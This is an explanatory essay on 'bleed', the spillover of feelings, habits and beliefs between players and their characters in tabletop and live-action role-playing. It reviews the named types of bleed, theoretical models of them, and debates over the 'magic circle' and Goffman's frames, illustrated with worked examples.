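# Bleed between player and character in live-action and tabletop role-playing games

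## What do people do when they play a character?

In a role-playing game, each participant plays a fictional character and improvises what that character says and does. In tabletop role-playing, people do this mainly by talking, around a table or over a video call. In live-action role-playing, or larp, they physically act as their characters, often in costume. Players of both kinds have long noticed that feelings from the game can stay with them afterwards, and that their own moods and grudges can affect how they play. They call this spillover between player and character "bleed".

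Tabletop role-playing dates from 1974, when Gary Gygax and Dave Arneson published *Dungeons & Dragons*, which added character-playing and storytelling to fantasy wargames. Groups in North America, Britain, Australia and the Nordic countries developed larp more or less separately in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Some wanted to act out *Dungeons & Dragons* physically, while others came to larp through historical re-enactment, theatre or Tolkien societies. In *A Brief Introduction to Role-playing Games and Cousin Activities*, Bowman, Diakolambrianou and colleagues distinguish computer role-playing games from both forms because they offer only the options that a programmer has coded, whereas players at a table or in a larp improvise freely within the rules.

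### At the table

In a five-person game of *Dungeons & Dragons*, four people play one character each, and the fifth, the game master, plays everybody and everything else. Indiana State Library's *Playing the Game* (2025), a guide for newcomers, describes play as a loop of three steps: the game master describes the situation, the players say what they want to do, and the game master describes the result. For example, the game master might say that the group is standing under a castle wall at night, with a light in one window. One player says, "I climb up to the window." Another says that her thief will stay below and keep watch. Both ways of speaking are normal, and players switch between "I" and "she" without noticing. The characters don't have to act together. Dungeons and Dragons Wiki's *Rhythm of Play (5e24)* gives the example of one adventurer searching a treasure chest while another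 studies a mysterious symbol.

The player decides only that the character tries to climb. If the outcome is in doubt, the game master sets a target number, say 15, and the player rolls a twenty-sided die. The character sheet, a few pages of paper or a screen, lists the character's attributes, skills and equipment. If it lists a bonus of 4 for climbing, a roll of 11 or more reaches the target, so the chance of success is one half. A player with "advantage" rolls twice and keeps the higher number, which raises the chance to three quarters. The game master then describes the result, such as the character getting a hand on the window sill, or knocking a stone loose and hearing the guards shout.

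Everyone at the table shares control of the story, though the game master usually has the most. D&D Beyond's *The Basics* lists the game master's roles as actor, director, improviser and referee. The game master speaks for the monsters and innkeepers, chooses what the characters run into, sets the pace and rules on unclear cases. Some newer games have no game master. In Avery Alder's *Dream Askew* (2018), the players together describe the world and the results of the characters' actions. A session commonly lasts an evening. Many groups play a campaign, in which the same characters return week after week for months or years, and a player can grow very attached to a character in that time.

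### On foot

mssv's *A Few Notes on Knutepunkt 2025* (2025), a newcomer's account of a larp conference in Oslo, describes an hour at the Dark Poetry Café. The organisers had furnished a small conference room with candles, comfortable chairs and red lighting, and a projector showed a rainy French city. Two players were the waiters. They scolded the newcomer for coming without a reservation and led the way to their worst table. Guests queued at an open microphone to recite poems from their phones, and the others clapped politely or cried "scandalous". The newcomer, by now a customer with opinions, declared that a true poet had no need of such devices and improvised some verses about a rat that controls a chef by sitting on his head. After an hour everybody had to leave.

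No one narrated any of this or rolled dice. A sign gave the setting and the tone (it called the event a party with "larp elements"), and the guests behaved like customers of such a café. Harviainen, Bienia and colleagues, in *Live-Action Role-Playing Games*, call the principle embodiment. When the player walks or speaks, so does the character, unless the player signals otherwise. Larpers therefore need rules mainly for things they cannot or should not do. They may fight with foam swords, settle a conflict with rock, paper, scissors, or hold out an empty hand and say that it contains a knife.

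Most larps take more preparation than the café did. Players may receive a written character with a past, goals and relationships, and how closely they must follow it varies by place. Koljonen (2020) writes in *Larp Safety Design Fundamentals* that Finnish larpers feel bound to play a character as written even when this gets dull, while Swedish larpers treat the description as a starting point and will override it for a good scene. Larps also have game masters, but they do much of their work before play begins because they cannot be in every room. Participants know what happens nearby and have to learn the rest from others, which the designer Eirik Fatland calls the "fog of larp". The thirty events from 1994 to 2010 that Stenros and Montola collected in *Nordic Larp* had between six and a thousand players and lasted from an afternoon to a week.

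Freeform, in the Nordic and American sense, falls between larp and tabletop. Players may sit or move around, and they rarely need costumes. A facilitator sets each scene and sometimes asks a player to speak the character's private thoughts aloud. In Australia, a freeform is usually a short convention game with characters written by the designer. In Britain, the word can mean an indoor larp based on conversation and intrigue.

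### Nordic larp and the people who write about it

Much of the theory of bleed comes from Nordic larp, a design tradition well suited to studying what playing a character does to the player. It is only one part of larping in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, where fantasy is still the most popular genre, as it is elsewhere. Harviainen and colleagues find a few general tendencies in Nordic larp. The organisers rarely earn anything, and the rules usually fit on a few pages. The conflicts are between the players' characters, and the idea of winning makes little sense. Players often "play to lose", letting a character spill a secret or crack under pressure because the result is more interesting for everybody. The subjects can be grim, and Stenros and Montola include larps about refugees, the German occupation of Norway and cancer. Players are expected to stay in character the whole time, in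 some cases for days.

The tradition has had a yearly conference since 1997, when a modest number of larpers from the four countries met in Oslo under the name Knutepunkt, or "nodal point", according to Tampere University's *Knutepunkt 2017*. The conference has since rotated among the countries, and is called Knutpunkt in Sweden, Knudepunkt in Denmark and Solmukohta in Finland. Harviainen and colleagues count more than thirty books produced by the conference since 2001. The books mix genres; Tampere University reports that the 2017 volume included retrospectives and "light academic analysis" alongside advice on looking after volunteers and feeding the players. Contributors to the 2025 book edited, reviewed and proofread one another's articles, and mssv, who wrote one of them, admits that some got less attention than they should have. The University of Jyväskylä's publication register lists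 the 2024 book, *Liminal Encounters*, edited by Kangas, Arjoranta and Kevätkoski (2024), as an "edited popularised work".

This matters mainly because role-playing researchers often cite the conference books as key texts, as Bowman and colleagues note. An idea can begin as one designer's explanation of one game and appear years later in a journal as an established concept, without anyone having tested it.

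The scholars are often role-players or game designers themselves. Stenros and Montola are lifelong role-players who research games at a university. Sarah Lynne Bowman, one of the most prolific writers on bleed, teaches at Uppsala University, organises events, designs games and chairs the board of the company Evocative Games. Koljonen is a designer who says she developed most of her terms herself, for teaching. The *Foreword* to one of the Uppsala group's textbooks opens by stating the belief that role-playing games can change people for the better.

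Testimony from experienced players is strong evidence for some purposes. Stenros and Montola argue that a larp is almost impossible to understand from the outside because its players are its only intended audience, and they have a point. Someone who has played forty larps will recognise a state of mind that an outside observer would miss. When experienced players in several countries describe the same thing, it probably happens. Their accounts are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, to whom, and why. People who hated their first larp are unlikely to keep playing and write about it, and even the most careful participant sees only a small part of the event.

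There is also formal research, though it is recent and many of the studies are small. The *International Journal of Role-Playing* published its first issue in December 2008 (Bowman, Torner and White, 2020, *Retrospective, Challenges, and Persistence*); its founders wanted a place where scholars and practitioners could talk to each other. In a recent study, Hilman interviewed nine tabletop players to explore whether bleed might make people more willing to challenge discrimination outside the game. Nine interviews can show how some players make sense of their play, but they cannot establish that the game made anyone bolder. Harviainen and colleagues, who are larp researchers themselves, judged the existing research on immersion (the sense of absorption in a game or a character) "sporadic and quite speculative".

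### Two points of view at once

Someone who plays a character follows events as both the character and the player, which role-playing scholars call "dual consciousness". The character and the player rarely want the same thing. In the Dark Poetry Café, the customer had every reason to resent the waiters and their worst table, but the person playing the customer was delighted with both. The fun depended on having the two reactions together.

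In a 1983 book on tabletop groups, the sociologist Gary Alan Fine divided the situation more finely into three frames, or shared understandings of what kind of situation this is. The social frame contains people, the game frame contains players, and the fictional frame contains characters. At the castle wall, the person may be thinking about the last bus, the player about needing to roll an 11, and the character about the guards. Someone can have all three thoughts within a few seconds.

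Players can usually keep their own point of view alongside the character's without effort, much as a reader can fear for a heroine while checking how many pages are left. But Bowman and colleagues retell a story from the comic actress Cariad Lloyd, who played the wife of a David Bowie figure in an improvised show that ran for 53 hours without a break. Halfway through, Lloyd said, "my brain broke, and I thought he was real". An anecdote about a night without sleep is weak evidence, but it suggests that players have to maintain their own point of view and may fail to when they are tired.

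A player sometimes speaks as the character (in character) and sometimes as themselves (out of character), and the others need to know which. At a table, players switch constantly. A player might threaten a guard in a growl and then ask for the crisps, and the others can tell the difference from tone or context. In a larp, everyone assumes that whatever a player says or does is in character, so a player who wants to step out of character has to signal it, for example by putting a fist on top of their head, making a T with their hands, or saying a phrase like "off-game".

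Nordic larpers use such signals sparingly. Koljonen describes a largely unspoken norm against talking out of character in the play area, which players vigorously enforce. Not all players like this norm. Mike Pohjola argued in a 2000 manifesto that immersion in character should be the main goal of role-playing. At the 2025 conference, he still objected to people dropping character during long larps, and others answered that staying in character for so long is physically and emotionally exhausting.

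Stage actors have a double awareness too, but they know from a script how the play will end, while players have no fixed script. Actors also perform for people who only watch, whereas players are each other's audience.

Players separate what happens in character from what happens out of character to protect people as well as to prevent confusion. Harviainen and colleagues explain that when one character is rude to another, the second character may take offence, but the second player should not act as if insulted. They add that this separation often blurs, for instance when the insult targets a physical trait of the player. Feelings can also outlast the game, as when people find themselves attracted to someone with whom they have played a romantic scene. In *Social Conflict in Role-Playing Communities*, Bowman found that bleed was one source of conflict in role-playing groups, along with ordinary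 ones such as schisms, love affairs and online communication.

Suppose that in a larp set at a royal court, the chancellor mocks a rival's weight in front of everyone, and the woman playing the rival is heavy herself. She stays in character and storms out, and afterwards several people tell her how good the scene was. On the train home she is still angry, even though she knows the chancellor doesn't exist. The man who played him chose the insult and could see that she was heavy, though he can say that it was only his character talking, and he may well mean it.

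## What is bleed, and what kinds are there?

Role-players would call the woman's anger on the train "bleed". The game designer Emily Care Boss introduced the word in 2007, in a talk on romance and gender at Ropecon, a Finnish role-playing convention. Her glossary on the website of her company, Black and Green Games, still defines it narrowly as an overlap between player and character emotions, which may be "positive, negative or otherwise".

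Boss belonged to Vi åker jeep, a collective of freeform designers whose style is called jeepform. The collective put the word "bleed" in an online dictionary and made it popular. *The Positive Negative Experience in Extreme Role-Playing* (Montola, 2010) quotes the entry, which describes thoughts and feelings passing in both directions between player and character. Its classic example is a player whose affection for another player changes how her character sees the other player's character. According to the entry, frightening a player through the character is often harder than the reverse, so a horror game does well to start with the player.

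Over fifteen years, the meaning of bleed widened from overlapping emotions to almost anything that passes between a person and a role. In her study of social conflict, Sarah Lynne Bowman also counted physical states and relationship dynamics as bleed. In her encyclopedia entry *Bleed*, Bowman (2022) added ideologies and personality traits and left the list open. She also applies the word to actors who fall for a co-star and to people who fall in love with a character in a single-player computer game.

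### Which way it runs

Bleed-in runs from player to character, as when a man argues with his sister on the phone before a game and his kindly priest then snaps at everyone in the tavern. Bleed-out runs from character to player, as when the priest buries an old friend and the man feels low for two days. Leonard and Thurman, in *Bleed-out on the Brain* (2018), include actions in bleed, as well as thoughts and feelings, and look mainly at how bleed-out affects relationships between players. It can start friendships or quarrels, and some players welcome it while others try to keep the game separate from their lives.

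Montola also distinguishes direct from indirect bleed. In direct bleed, the player's reaction resembles the character's. At the royal court, the rival is humiliated and furious, and so is the woman playing her. In indirect bleed, the player has a strong feeling that the character does not share. The chancellor enjoys his joke, but the man who played him lies awake ashamed of it. Montola's own example is a player who feels guilty about what a remorseless character did.

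Indirect bleed doesn't fit the metaphor of bleeding well. The player's shame can't have come from the chancellor, who felt none. The player is judging the scene himself, which he can do only because he never wholly became the chancellor. Later definitions mostly describe something passing between player and character, and they have no obvious place for indirect bleed, although players do report it. One of Montola's interviewees, for example, was disgusted by what he had come up with while playing a rapist.

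### The named types

Theorists named the kinds of bleed one at a time, as they noticed new things that cross over between player and character. Annika Waern described romantic bleed in 2010. Whitney "Strix" Beltrán wrote about ego bleed in 2012, drawing on Carl Jung's archetypes, the recurring figures of myth. Jonaya Kemper described emancipatory bleed in 2017. Kjell Hedgard Hugaas, a Norwegian designer and researcher, coined procedural and memetic bleed in 2019. "Memetic" comes from Richard Dawkins's "meme", a unit of culture that people copy from one another. Hugaas added identity bleed in *Bleed and Identity* (2024).

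| Type | What passes between player and character | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Feelings | A character's grief leaves the player low for two days |
| Procedural | Posture, movement, physical skills and habits | After three days as a soldier, a player still walks in step |
| Memetic | Ideas, opinions and convictions | A player who defended the monarchy in character starts to see its merits |
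| Ego | Personality traits and archetypal qualities | A timid player who was a queen all weekend finds herself giving orders |
| Relationship (including romantic) | Ties between people | Two players whose characters were enemies are wary of each other at breakfast |
| Emancipatory | A marginalised player's experience of liberation through a character | A gay player with a hostile family plays a man whose village is glad of his marriage |
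| Identity | The player's sense of who they are | A player tries out another gender in a larp and comes to see it as their own |

Bowman's entry also lists design bleed, a term Ida Toft and Sabine Harrer proposed in 2020 for the way a designer's standpoint shapes a game.

### Components and complexes

By 2024 people had named many types of bleed, but nobody had worked out how they were related. Hugaas built a model to sort these existing types. He gathered no new data and chose not to judge whether each type belonged on the list.

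He starts from a loose working definition of bleed, that some aspect spills over from player to character or back, and checks each type against it. He drops design bleed, which doesn't fit because it concerns the designer, and divides the remaining types into two groups. Emotional, memetic and procedural bleed are the basic components. Relationship, ego, emancipatory and identity bleed are higher complexes, which combine several components or add some use or effect beyond the spillover itself. He concedes that no type is purely basic or purely complex.

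A complex can contain some or all of the components, so one experience of relationship bleed may combine feelings, ideas and bodily habits. One complex can also contain another. All ego bleed is part of identity bleed, but identity bleed also includes social roles and group membership, which Beltrán's Jungian idea of ego bleed largely leaves out.

Suppose Ida spends a weekend playing a strike leader in a larp about dockworkers. On Monday she stands straighter than before and plants her feet when somebody contradicts her. She is convinced that her office needs a union, though unions had never interested her. She also can't stop thinking about Jonas, who played the strike leader's husband.

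In Hugaas's terms, the posture is procedural bleed-out and the conviction is memetic bleed-out. Both are basic components. The crush is romantic bleed, a kind of relationship bleed, and therefore a complex. It might contain longing (emotional), a belief that Jonas is brave and loyal, as the husband was (memetic), and a habit of looking for him whenever she enters a room (procedural). If Ida also begins to think of herself as someone who stands up to people, she has identity bleed. Whether bleed is emancipatory depends on the player's life rather than on what crossed over, so the term applies here only if Ida belongs to a marginalised group and feels freed from something.

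Sorting her weekend like this helps Ida see that her belief about Jonas is separate from her longing for him, and she can check the belief over a coffee. But the model doesn't help her find out where any of it came from. She may have liked Jonas before the larp, in which case the feeling first passed from her to her character, as in the jeepform dictionary's example. The model also gives her no reason to expect the posture to outlast the crush.

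*Bleed in Dungeons & Dragons* (2025), by Maxime Scholte Albers and Jan de Wit, proposes four categories of bleed for use in a questionnaire: emotional, social, cognitive and behavioural. Scholte Albers and de Wit found the existing categories too uneven, since emotional bleed covers every feeling while romantic bleed covers a single kind of attachment. Their categories are more equal in breadth and are based on how bleed shows in the player, not on its underlying mechanisms. Hugaas's memetic, ego and identity bleed all become cognitive, procedural bleed becomes behavioural, and relationship bleed becomes social. Emancipatory bleed has no counterpart among the four.

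Under this scheme, Ida's posture is behavioural and her conviction cognitive. Her crush could be social or emotional, and Hugaas handles it better because he expects such experiences to combine several kinds of bleed. Leaving out emancipatory bleed is an improvement, though, because the term names a benefit rather than something that crosses over. Neither scheme has much evidence behind it. When forty-two players filled in the questionnaire, their answers did not cluster as the researchers had planned, and a group that small could not have settled the matter anyway.

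### Bleed that nobody notices

Players' reports of bleed range from heavy bleed at every event to none at all. Hugaas doubts players who say they have never experienced it. He argues that people are always forming their identities, and that bleed is so closely connected to that process that no player is likely to be exempt. A player who reports none has probably had bleed too weak to notice. Hugaas calls the intensity at which a player begins to notice bleed the bleed perception threshold.

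Hugaas compares the bleed threshold to the threshold of hearing. A sound can be present even when it is too faint to hear or another sound drowns it out. The bleed threshold differs between players and changes with time and situation. In his example, a player notices bleed for most of an event, stops noticing it for a while afterwards, and then notices it again. He expects emotional bleed to have the lowest threshold and procedural bleed a high one, since people are seldom aware of how they move. That would help explain why players who say "bleed" usually mean feelings.

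Researchers learn about bleed mostly from what players tell them, and people often fail to notice changes in themselves. Hugaas, in *Bleed as Intrapersonal Conflict* (2026), adds that whether players report bleed also depends on whether they know the concept, have a community that accepts it, and feel comfortable sharing something personal. The number of players who report bleed may therefore be quite different from the number who have it.

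Hugaas extends the idea to everybody, writing in the 2026 paper that bleed "will always be part of any role-playing experience". If a player says after forty larps that nothing has ever crossed over between her and her characters, his account implies that she has a high threshold, plays mild games, or both. No report she gave could count against his claim, because the strength of the bleed and the height of the threshold may both change from hour to hour, and nobody has measured either, so a theorist can fit them to any pattern of reports.

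Hugaas compares unnoticed bleed with sound too quiet to hear, but a microphone can detect such sound, and researchers need a similar way to detect bleed. For some types, a test is easy to imagine. A researcher could film how players walk before and after a larp, or ask their opinions on strikes a month before and a month after, and compare them with people who spent the weekend at a chess tournament. If the larpers changed more, including those who reported no bleed, Hugaas would have real support. Unnoticed feelings are harder to test for. Hugaas also draws a comparison with the pain threshold, but it is doubtful whether a pain that nobody feels is a pain. He lists a scale of bleed intensity among the things that researchers still have to develop.

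The threshold also accounts only for players who miss bleed that is there, but presumably players can also find bleed that isn't. A player who has slept four hours a night, eaten badly and said goodbye to fifty friends will probably be sad afterwards, and if she has just been to a workshop on bleed, she may call that sadness bleed. The threshold is a good reason to be cautious about self-reports, but the claim that "everybody bleeds" is a guess for now.

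### Does the word cover too much?

Montola observed in 2010 that nobody had defined bleed psychologically and that people used the word inconsistently. He treated it mainly as a way for designers to discuss their aims. Fourteen years later Hugaas still called the term "nebulous" and thought this might be why scholars sometimes avoid it. His newest paper adds to the difficulty by describing bleed as a spillover, a process of identity formation, and a conflict between the player's established sense of self and the self experienced in play. These descriptions do not all fit every case, since a happy crush is a spillover but hardly a conflict.

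Using "bleed" as a broad label for a family of effects does little harm, but using it as an explanation does more. A soldier's walk, a political conversion and an infatuation probably have different causes, and calling them all bleed doesn't explain any of them. The effects are also too varied for "How common is bleed?" to have a useful answer, though a narrower question such as "How many players still feel a character's grief the next day?" could have one.

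Klein and Voorhees (2024), in *It's All Fun and Games ‘Till Somebody Loses an I*, object to the metaphor of bleed. Liquids leak without anyone deciding that they should, so talk of bleeding and seeping can hide what people do. They studied a live-streamed tabletop game in which the game master put a player's character through a sexual assault. In their view, the people playing blended the frames of player and character, turn by turn, and others can hold them to account for it.

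In the court larp, the woman might be angry with the man playing the chancellor for ordinary reasons, since he chose the insult. Calling her anger bleed makes it sound like something that happened inside her, and therefore her problem.

Klein and Voorhees's account fits insults and unwanted scenes better than it fits Ida's posture, which nobody imposed on her and which she didn't choose. Bowman describes bleed as mostly unconscious and unpredictable, but adds that some players steer their characters towards situations they hope will produce it.

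### Immersion and ordinary learning

Montola considers direct bleed similar to character immersion, the sense of thinking and feeling as the character. Scholte Albers and de Wit distinguish the two. They say an immersed player temporarily replaces her own feelings with the character's, whereas bleed changes something in her own identity. (This can't be quite right for bleed-in, where the character changes.) They treat immersion as a step toward bleed.

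Suppose a player weeps with her character at a graveside but has forgotten about it by the time she leaves. She has had direct bleed by Montola's definition, but only immersion by Scholte Albers and de Wit's. The latter definition is clearer, though it excludes much of what players mean by the word. Bleed doesn't seem to require deep immersion, either. The man who had quarrelled with his sister brought his temper to the table without being at all absorbed in playing the priest.

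Learning is harder to separate from bleed. Hugaas describes a player who is nervous about public speaking, manages it in a larp, and concludes that she is capable of it. He then grants that players sometimes change their view of themselves without any bleed. Her new confidence need not have come from the character, because she really did speak in public, to real people. Yet a few pages later he describes a player who proves resilient in character and comes to think of herself as resilient. He calls that identity bleed, though it is hard to see how it differs from the first case.

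Physical skills raise the same difficulty. Hugaas counts them under procedural bleed, but a player who learns to tie a bowline while playing a sailor learns it through her own practice. Even if the sailor has tied bowlines since childhood in the story, he is fictional and has no actual skill to pass on to her.

A rough test for beliefs is whether the player still has grounds for the change after asking where it came from. The nervous speaker does, because the speech really took place. Ida may or may not have grounds for her conviction about the union. If the larp led her to look at pay and hours in her own office, and she didn't like what she found, she has learned something. If she has no reason that applies outside the docks, she has kept the strike leader's opinion, and bleed is a good word for that.

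## Is play separate from ordinary life?

The word "bleed" implies that a boundary normally separates play from ordinary life. Game scholars call this boundary the "magic circle" and have argued about it for years. Some think the idea is indispensable, and others want to abandon it. The more separate play is from ordinary life, the more surprising it should be when a player goes home angry after a game.

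The phrase "magic circle" comes from the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga, whose *Homo Ludens* (1938) treats play as a source of culture. He wrote that all play happens in a playground that people mark off beforehand, physically or in their minds. The magic circle is just one of his examples, along with tennis courts, card-tables, temples and courts of justice. Special rules hold in each of these "temporary worlds within the ordinary world". *In Defence of a Magic Circle* (Stenros, 2014) counts only six uses of the term in the English translation.

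The separation of play from ordinary life is important to Huizinga. He thought that play brings a limited perfection into a disorderly world, and he compared law, war and religion with play because they also set certain times and places apart. In *Erasing the Magic Circle*, Calleja (2012) sees a contradiction here, as earlier critics did. If play is part of law, war and religion, it is hard to say what "ordinary life" is, or where play stops.

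Game designers took up the phrase "magic circle" much later and for a narrower purpose. Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman made it famous with their textbook *Rules of Play*. *This Is Not a Game* (Salen and Zimmerman, 2003), a set of extracts from the book, uses the phrase as shorthand for the special place in time and space that a game creates. Their example is a backgammon set on a coffee table. While the set is a decoration, nobody minds if a piece is out of place or missing. Once two friends sit down to play, the position of every piece matters to them.

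In *Jerked Around by the Magic Circle*, Zimmerman admits that he and Salen "more or less invented the concept" of the magic circle. He writes that they offered it to designers as a tool, and that designers should judge it by its usefulness. Huizinga had made a claim about what play is, while Salen and Zimmerman were mostly pointing out that starting a game changes what things mean. But their textbook also described the space inside the circle as "enclosed and separate from the real world", and critics have quoted that phrase since.

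### What players bring in with them

Consalvo (2009), in *There is No Magic Circle*, describes a crowd in the online game *Final Fantasy XI* slapping, poking and shouting at a character called Kofgood because they thought the character's player was selling the game's currency for real money. The crowd used fictional slaps to express a real grievance about money and fairness.

She also discusses a program that plays *World of Warcraft* for its owner, walking a character along a set path and killing whatever it meets. The company that runs the game forbids it. Some people use the program to raise characters for sale, while others have already raised several by hand and can't face doing it again. Asking only whether these players have broken the circle misses this difference. Consalvo concludes that the ordinary rules of life do apply in games, alongside and in competition with the game's own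 rules.

Calleja argues that no boundary could keep out players' personal and social histories. He cites survey research in which players of online role-playing games spent an average of 22 hours a week on them, and many described the game as a second job. One player, who had ended up leading a guild (a players' club), complained that "politics and social etiquette followed me in". Calleja also objects that play is part of reality, so it makes no sense to draw a line between the two. He wants scholars to drop the term "magic circle".

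Most of this evidence comes from online computer games, which people fit around work and housework for months. A weekend larp has a much clearer beginning and end, but the main objection applies to role-players at least as strongly, since they often play with friends, partners and former partners.

Salen and Zimmerman discuss a larp that combined ordinary rules with special ones. For years Nick Fortugno ran *Seasons of Darkness*, a game about rival vampire clans, in New York parks and stations. A touch on the arm usually meant what it means anywhere, perhaps sympathy or a request to stop talking. Crossed arms meant that the character was invisible, and the other players had to act as if nobody was there. Commuters walked through the scene without knowing a game was under way, but everyone playing knew when it was on, because Fortugno opened and closed each session by blowing imaginary pixie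 dust over them.

### A boundary made by agreement

Defenders of the magic circle reply that hardly anyone ever thought it completely separated play from ordinary life. The game scholar Jesper Juul argued in *The magic circle and the puzzle piece* (2008) that much of the criticism rests on a misreading, since Huizinga, Salen and Zimmerman had all said that players create the circle themselves. The misreading is understandable, and Aupers, in an essay on *World of Warcraft*, also reads Huizinga as describing "hermetically sealed boundaries".

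Stenros looked for scholars who had insisted on a strict border between play and everything else, and found almost none. The nearest was the French writer Roger Caillois, who complained in 1958 that cheats and professionals corrupt play. But Caillois thought that play should be strictly separate, not that it is. Players can have an agreement to leave their grudges at home even if some of them break it.

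Montola described the magic circle in 2009 as a contract of this kind. The contract bars players from bringing outside motives and personal histories into the game, and from taking game events into ordinary life. Players often do both. Stenros accepts this, and adds that the other players may renegotiate the contract or pretend not to notice.

Stenros's main contribution is to separate three boundaries that people tend to treat as one. The first is psychological. A person in a playful mood feels protected from real consequences, as if inside a bubble. The second is the social contract, for which Stenros keeps the name "magic circle". The third is the arena, a place or product that a culture recognises as meant for play. A tennis court, for example, is still a tennis court when it is empty.

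One of these boundaries can fail while another holds. The woman in the court larp probably stopped feeling protected when the chancellor mocked her weight, but she stayed in character, so the contract held. An observer checking whether anyone had broken the frame of the game would have found nothing wrong.

In his philosophical objection, Calleja is right that play is real, but play can still have a boundary, because a boundary can separate two parts of ordinary life. Huizinga's own list includes an example, the court of justice. A court is as real as the rest of the city, yet a witness who lies under oath there commits a crime, while telling the same lie in the corridor usually isn't one.

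This defence makes the magic circle a rather modest idea. Zimmerman calls it so simple as to be "almost banal" and grants that almost any social space could count as one. Even if we know that players agree on a boundary, we still don't know what crosses it.

### Goffman's membrane

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave a more exact account in 1961, over a decade before *Dungeons & Dragons*. In Stenros's summary, Goffman holds that a game puts a frame around events, which determines how people understand them. Some rules cover what players should ignore, such as whether the chess pieces are cardboard or gold, or what jobs the players have. Other rules, which Goffman calls transformation rules, govern how facts from outside may enter the game and in what form. For instance, age may decide who moves first, and Stenros suggests that a person's social status might get them a better character in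 a role-playing game.

Goffman compared the boundary around such an encounter to a membrane that keeps some things out and lets others through in altered form. Sometimes outside matters intrude so much that the game collapses.

This describes the court larp well. Everyone should have ignored the players' real bodies, but the chancellor's joke drew attention to one of them. The insult was nominally about a fictional courtier, but what it mocked came from real life almost unchanged. It is also bleed-in when a player is fond of a friend and the player's princess trusts the friend's knight for no reason in the story, but there the fondness has become a character's trust, which the players can use in the story.

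Creane (2021), in *Let the Magic Circle Bleed*, compares the magic circle to a cell membrane, which lets some things through and blocks others. Her to-do list doesn't carry over into a game, and washing fictional clothes doesn't clean her real ones, but other things do cross. In the computer game *Undertale*, she killed a character early on, regretted it and started again, but the narrator kept reminding her of the killing. This made her think with regret about real insects she had killed because she was too lazy to carry them outside.

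*The Game Frame* (Deterding, 2009) argues that Goffman's theory of frames explains how people keep the boundary between play and ordinary life in place. The membrane metaphor doesn't explain this. In Goffman's theory, participants pay attention to the same things, interpret them in the same way and act accordingly, and each person's behaviour corrects the others'. If one guest at the royal court asks another where she bought her shoes, the second can quietly repair the frame by naming a cobbler in the capital. Signals such as Fortugno's pixie dust mark where the frame begins and ends.

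Goffman later dropped the metaphor of a membrane and wrote about "keying", in which people take a familiar activity and treat it as something else. Consalvo gives the example of a wedding rehearsal, which looks much like a wedding, though everyone present knows that it does not marry the couple.

### One sentence, three levels

Fine's three frames apply Goffman's theory to the gaming table. Participants are people in the social frame, players in the game frame and characters in the fictional frame. Fine calls a move towards the fiction up-keying and a move back towards daily life down-keying, which a ringing phone can cause instantly. Consalvo, who prefers this scheme to the magic circle, says Fine thought that people switch frames especially fast in activities they have chosen freely, and that the real world will always intrude.

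Tom's character climbs the castle wall, meets the guards and falls back down, badly hurt, next to the thief keeping watch. Tom turns to Anna, who plays the thief, and says, "You never back me up."

In the fictional frame, Tom's wounded climber is accusing Anna's thief of cowardice, and Anna might growl, "I was watching the street, as you asked." In the game frame, Tom is pointing out that Anna could have spent her turn helping him, which would have let him roll twice and keep the higher number. She might answer, "Sorry, I forgot I could." In the social frame, Tom and Anna share a flat, and last week she said nothing while the landlord blamed him for a broken window, so she might ask, "Is this about the window?"

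The words fit all three frames, and Tom himself may not know which he meant. Anna settles the question for the moment by choosing a reply. If she asks about the window and he says it was only his character talking, he is appealing to alibi, the understanding that a character's acts don't count as evidence about the player.

Fine's scheme clearly shows how one remark can carry a real quarrel into a fictional one without anybody leaving the game. It is less useful for explaining what happens next. People change frames much faster than they change moods. Anna can switch from the window to the guards in a second, but if the remark hurt, it will probably still hurt while she is rolling the die.

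### The banana telephone

Psychologists have studied the boundary between play and ordinary life by asking what happens in the mind of someone who pretends. *Identity Fusion between Imaginary Characters and Oneself During Moral Dilemmas* (Holmes, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an account of pretence that Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published in 2000. Holmes, Zhang and colleagues read this account as dividing pretence into four parts, which they illustrate with a child's game.

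Someone pretending that a banana is a telephone starts with that premise and infers that the banana can make and receive calls. She can then embellish the premise however she likes, for example by calling her mother or ordering a pizza. Finally, she acts it out by holding the banana to her head and talking. Tabletop players do the same with a premise about a castle.

Throughout the call, the pretender knows that no prize is coming. Holmes and colleagues call this "cognitive quarantine", the ability to recognise that imagined events don't influence the real world and that the real world need not influence the imagined one. They trace the idea to a 1987 paper by Alan Leslie. Without something like it, a toddler who saw her father talking into a banana might conclude that bananas are telephones.

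The quarantine can't be complete, even in this simple case. The pretender can work out what a banana telephone does only because she knows what real telephones do. Players who imagine a castle likewise rely on what they know about walls, ladders and tired guards. Without such knowledge, nobody could develop the premise into play.

What gets out of the game is a harder question, because the definition is ambiguous. It could mean that players recognise the fiction as having no influence, or that the fiction actually has none. The woman on the train knows that the chancellor doesn't exist, but she is still angry. Her quarantine has kept false beliefs out of her picture of the world without stopping the game from affecting her, so it satisfies only the first reading. Holmes and colleagues consider the second, stricter reading implausible. They expected the quarantine to be porous, and tested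 this in an experiment with invented *Dungeons & Dragons* characters.

### What each account predicts about bleed

Too many experienced players report bleed for play to be well described as strictly separate from ordinary life. If it were, bleed would be an anomaly, and a player who brought feelings home would have played badly or have something wrong with her. The remedy would be to try harder to keep the game and her life apart. Strict separation may still have some influence as a rule about how people ought to play, and a player who believes in it has a reason to keep quiet about bleed.

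On the contract view, only some bleed involves a broken agreement. The man playing the chancellor arguably broke one, or took advantage of a vague one. But nobody broke an agreement when Ida came home from the dockworkers' larp standing straighter, so the contract can't explain the change in her posture.

If the boundary around play is a membrane, as Goffman suggests, then bleed is ordinary and things change as they cross. This helps explain indirect bleed, since the chancellor's pleasure in his joke could turn into shame in the man who played him. But the membrane idea is compatible with almost any result until somebody specifies which things cross and what they turn into.

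Fine's levels suggest one such specification. Bleed should be more likely when words or acts make sense in the social frame as well as the fictional one. Examples include insults about a player's body, flirting, and complaints such as "You never back me up." A curse on a character's magic sword should do less harm, because it makes sense only within the fiction.

Under the weaker form of cognitive quarantine, beliefs about the fiction should stay in the game while feelings, habits and general opinions carry over into ordinary life. On Monday morning Ida doesn't believe that the docks are on strike or that Jonas is her husband, but she thinks her office needs a union and still looks for Jonas whenever she walks into a room.

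## When does a character excuse what the player does?

Tom can tell Anna that only his climber was complaining, and the man who played the chancellor can say that only the chancellor was cruel. Both men would be relying on alibi. The chancellor's player would be claiming that nobody can learn anything about him from the insult. He can't claim to have been elsewhere, as a defendant with an alibi would in a criminal court, because a roomful of people watched him deliver it.

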